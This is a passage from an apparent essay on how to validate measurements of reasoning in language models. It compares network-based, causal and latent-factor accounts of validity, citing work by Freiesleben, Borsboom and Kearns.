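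An evaluator can also test whether a scale describes changes within one language model by reducing the model's space for reasoning in several stages and recording which items it stops solving. If it stops solving the hardest items first, as the scale predicts, the scale's order of difficulty applies within this model as well as between models. If it stops solving them in some other order, the scale still ranks language models but poorly describes what makes items hard for this one.

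### What validity requires

Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Freiesleben defends Cronbach and Meehl's original idea that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations with other constructs and test scores. To measure reasoning, researchers would first write down which tasks it covers and how it should relate to, say, working memory and emotional intelligence. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

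The best argument for this approach is that researchers can study a language model's reasoning without first proving that an entity called "reasoning" exists inside it. They can also test the model much more thoroughly than psychologists can test a person, because it can take hundreds of benchmarks.

The approach works less well when nearly all tasks correlate with each other. Across the 19 tasks Kearns studied, the average correlation was .64, and still .48 after accounting for model size. A positive correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing. Low correlations where the network predicts them would be more informative. If the results don't match the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben suggests suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

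In 2004, Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a stricter account, in which the attribute must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. They put the idea more simply in *Validity and Truth*, where a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Freiesleben quotes their objection to networks, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size."

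The causal account suits process models well because a process model is a claim about what produces the answers. Freiesleben objects that it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and that interpretability research has mostly identified narrow mechanisms, such as those for addition. This is a serious objection to causal claims about reasoning in general, but a much weaker one to a claim about how a language model adds, because that claim is about a narrow mechanism.

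Freiesleben responds to the demand for causes by arguing that real causal structure should at least produce systematic correlations, so checking for them is a necessary first step. This is reasonable for abilities on which language models differ. But if every language model adds in the same way, the addition procedure produces no differences between models, so there is no correlation to find. Researchers can still create a difference by intervening, for example by swapping the internal activity that represents a digit.

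Kearns takes a third approach and asks for a statistical model that extracts capabilities from many benchmark scores. In his version, a language model's size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores, with some measurement error. The approach is attractive mainly because it gives definite predictions, such as that a capability estimated from 18 tasks should predict scores on the nineteenth. Researchers also don't have to decide in advance which human abilities language models have.

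Kearns's model predicted the highest scores on left-out tasks better than a rival method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = .64). The dominant general factor seems to break up because his model uses a curved relationship between capabilities and scores. Kearns instead credits the inclusion of the language models' size, since he considers the factor a stand-in for size. But a version with the same curve and without size also split the factor into three, with almost the same shares of the variance (41%, 37% and 14%). He doesn't claim that the capabilities cause the scores, since he only observed the language models and didn't intervene on them.

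An evaluator can choose among these standards according to the claim being tested. Suppose the claim is that a language model adds column by column, using the carries in its trace. The direct evidence comes from changing a written carry, which requires only one language model. Correlations between arithmetic benchmarks across thousands of language models are almost irrelevant to this claim, however well a capability model fits them. If the claim is that the same language model is good at mathematical reasoning, an experiment on carries is far too narrow. The evaluator then needs to know how well the model does on other mathematical tasks, and whether those tasks have more in common with each other than with non-mathematical tasks.
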